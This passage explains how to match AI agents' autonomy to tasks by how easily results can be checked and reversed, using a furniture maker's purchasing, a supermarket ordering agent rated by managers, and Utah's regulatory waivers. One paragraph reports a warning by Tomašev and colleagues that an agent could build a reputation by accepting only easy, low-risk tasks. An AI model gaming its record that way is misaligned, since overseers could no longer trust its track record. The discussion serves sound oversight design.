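A permit could cover prescription renewals or orders for boxes because both happen often, each case resembles earlier ones, and a competent person can judge one in a few minutes. *AGIBenchmark* includes a purchasing task of this kind, which a program can mark. The agent must place exactly one order, with the cheapest supplier that meets the requirements, at the right price and quantity.

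Now suppose the furniture maker asks its agent to choose the software that will run its warehouse for the next three years. A reviewer would need days to judge the choice, and two good buyers might disagree about it. The company would learn whether the choice was right only after a year or two, and even then it wouldn't know how the rejected supplier would have done. Because the company makes perhaps one such decision a year, a supervised period of 300 cases would take about 300 years.

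Tomašev and colleagues identify two features of a task that matter here: how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can reverse it. The furniture maker's tasks differ in both.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Ordering boxes: the agent acts alone within its limits | Paying an invoice: separate software checks first |
| Hard to check | Drafting a plan for a negotiation: the agent drafts, a buyer decides | Signing a three-year contract: a person decides |

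They suggest breaking a hard task into pieces that somebody can check. The agent could collect quotes, test each one against the company's requirements and add up the costs, while the head of purchasing makes the choice. This helps, but checking the pieces doesn't show whether the agent left out a good supplier when it collected the quotes, and the head of purchasing can choose only from the suppliers she sees.

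Where there is no right answer to check against, approval ratings are an easy but limited substitute. In *Flowr* (2026), an agent drafted orders for a supermarket chain, including one set worth $30,203 to cover seven days, and flagged the items it was unsure about for a person to review. Supply chain managers rated the orders 4.7 out of 5. Like Utah's agreement rates for renewals, this rating shows that experienced people found the agent's decisions sensible. The supermarket could have learned more by counting how often shelves ran empty or food went to waste over those seven days.

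A good record on easy tasks shouldn't qualify an agent for harder ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The furniture maker's 1,200 clean orders for boxes and tape are weak evidence of how its agent would handle contracts, so the company should keep a separate record for each kind of task, as Utah now does for each group of drugs.

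### Utah's waivers outside medicine

Utah offers waivers in any regulated field, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy invites companies outside health care to apply. However, all the office's known agreements concern health. The office says this is because clinical care is among the state's most heavily regulated activities and the rules for it lag well behind what AI tools can do.

The furniture maker would have nothing to apply for, because a waiver is useful only when a state rule blocks the product. Home appraisal would be a better candidate, since states license appraisers. An AI system could value thousands of houses without seeing the agreed price, and the state could compare its figures with the sale prices and with those of licensed appraisers. Federal rules would still apply to many mortgages, but the state would learn within months how often the system was badly wrong.
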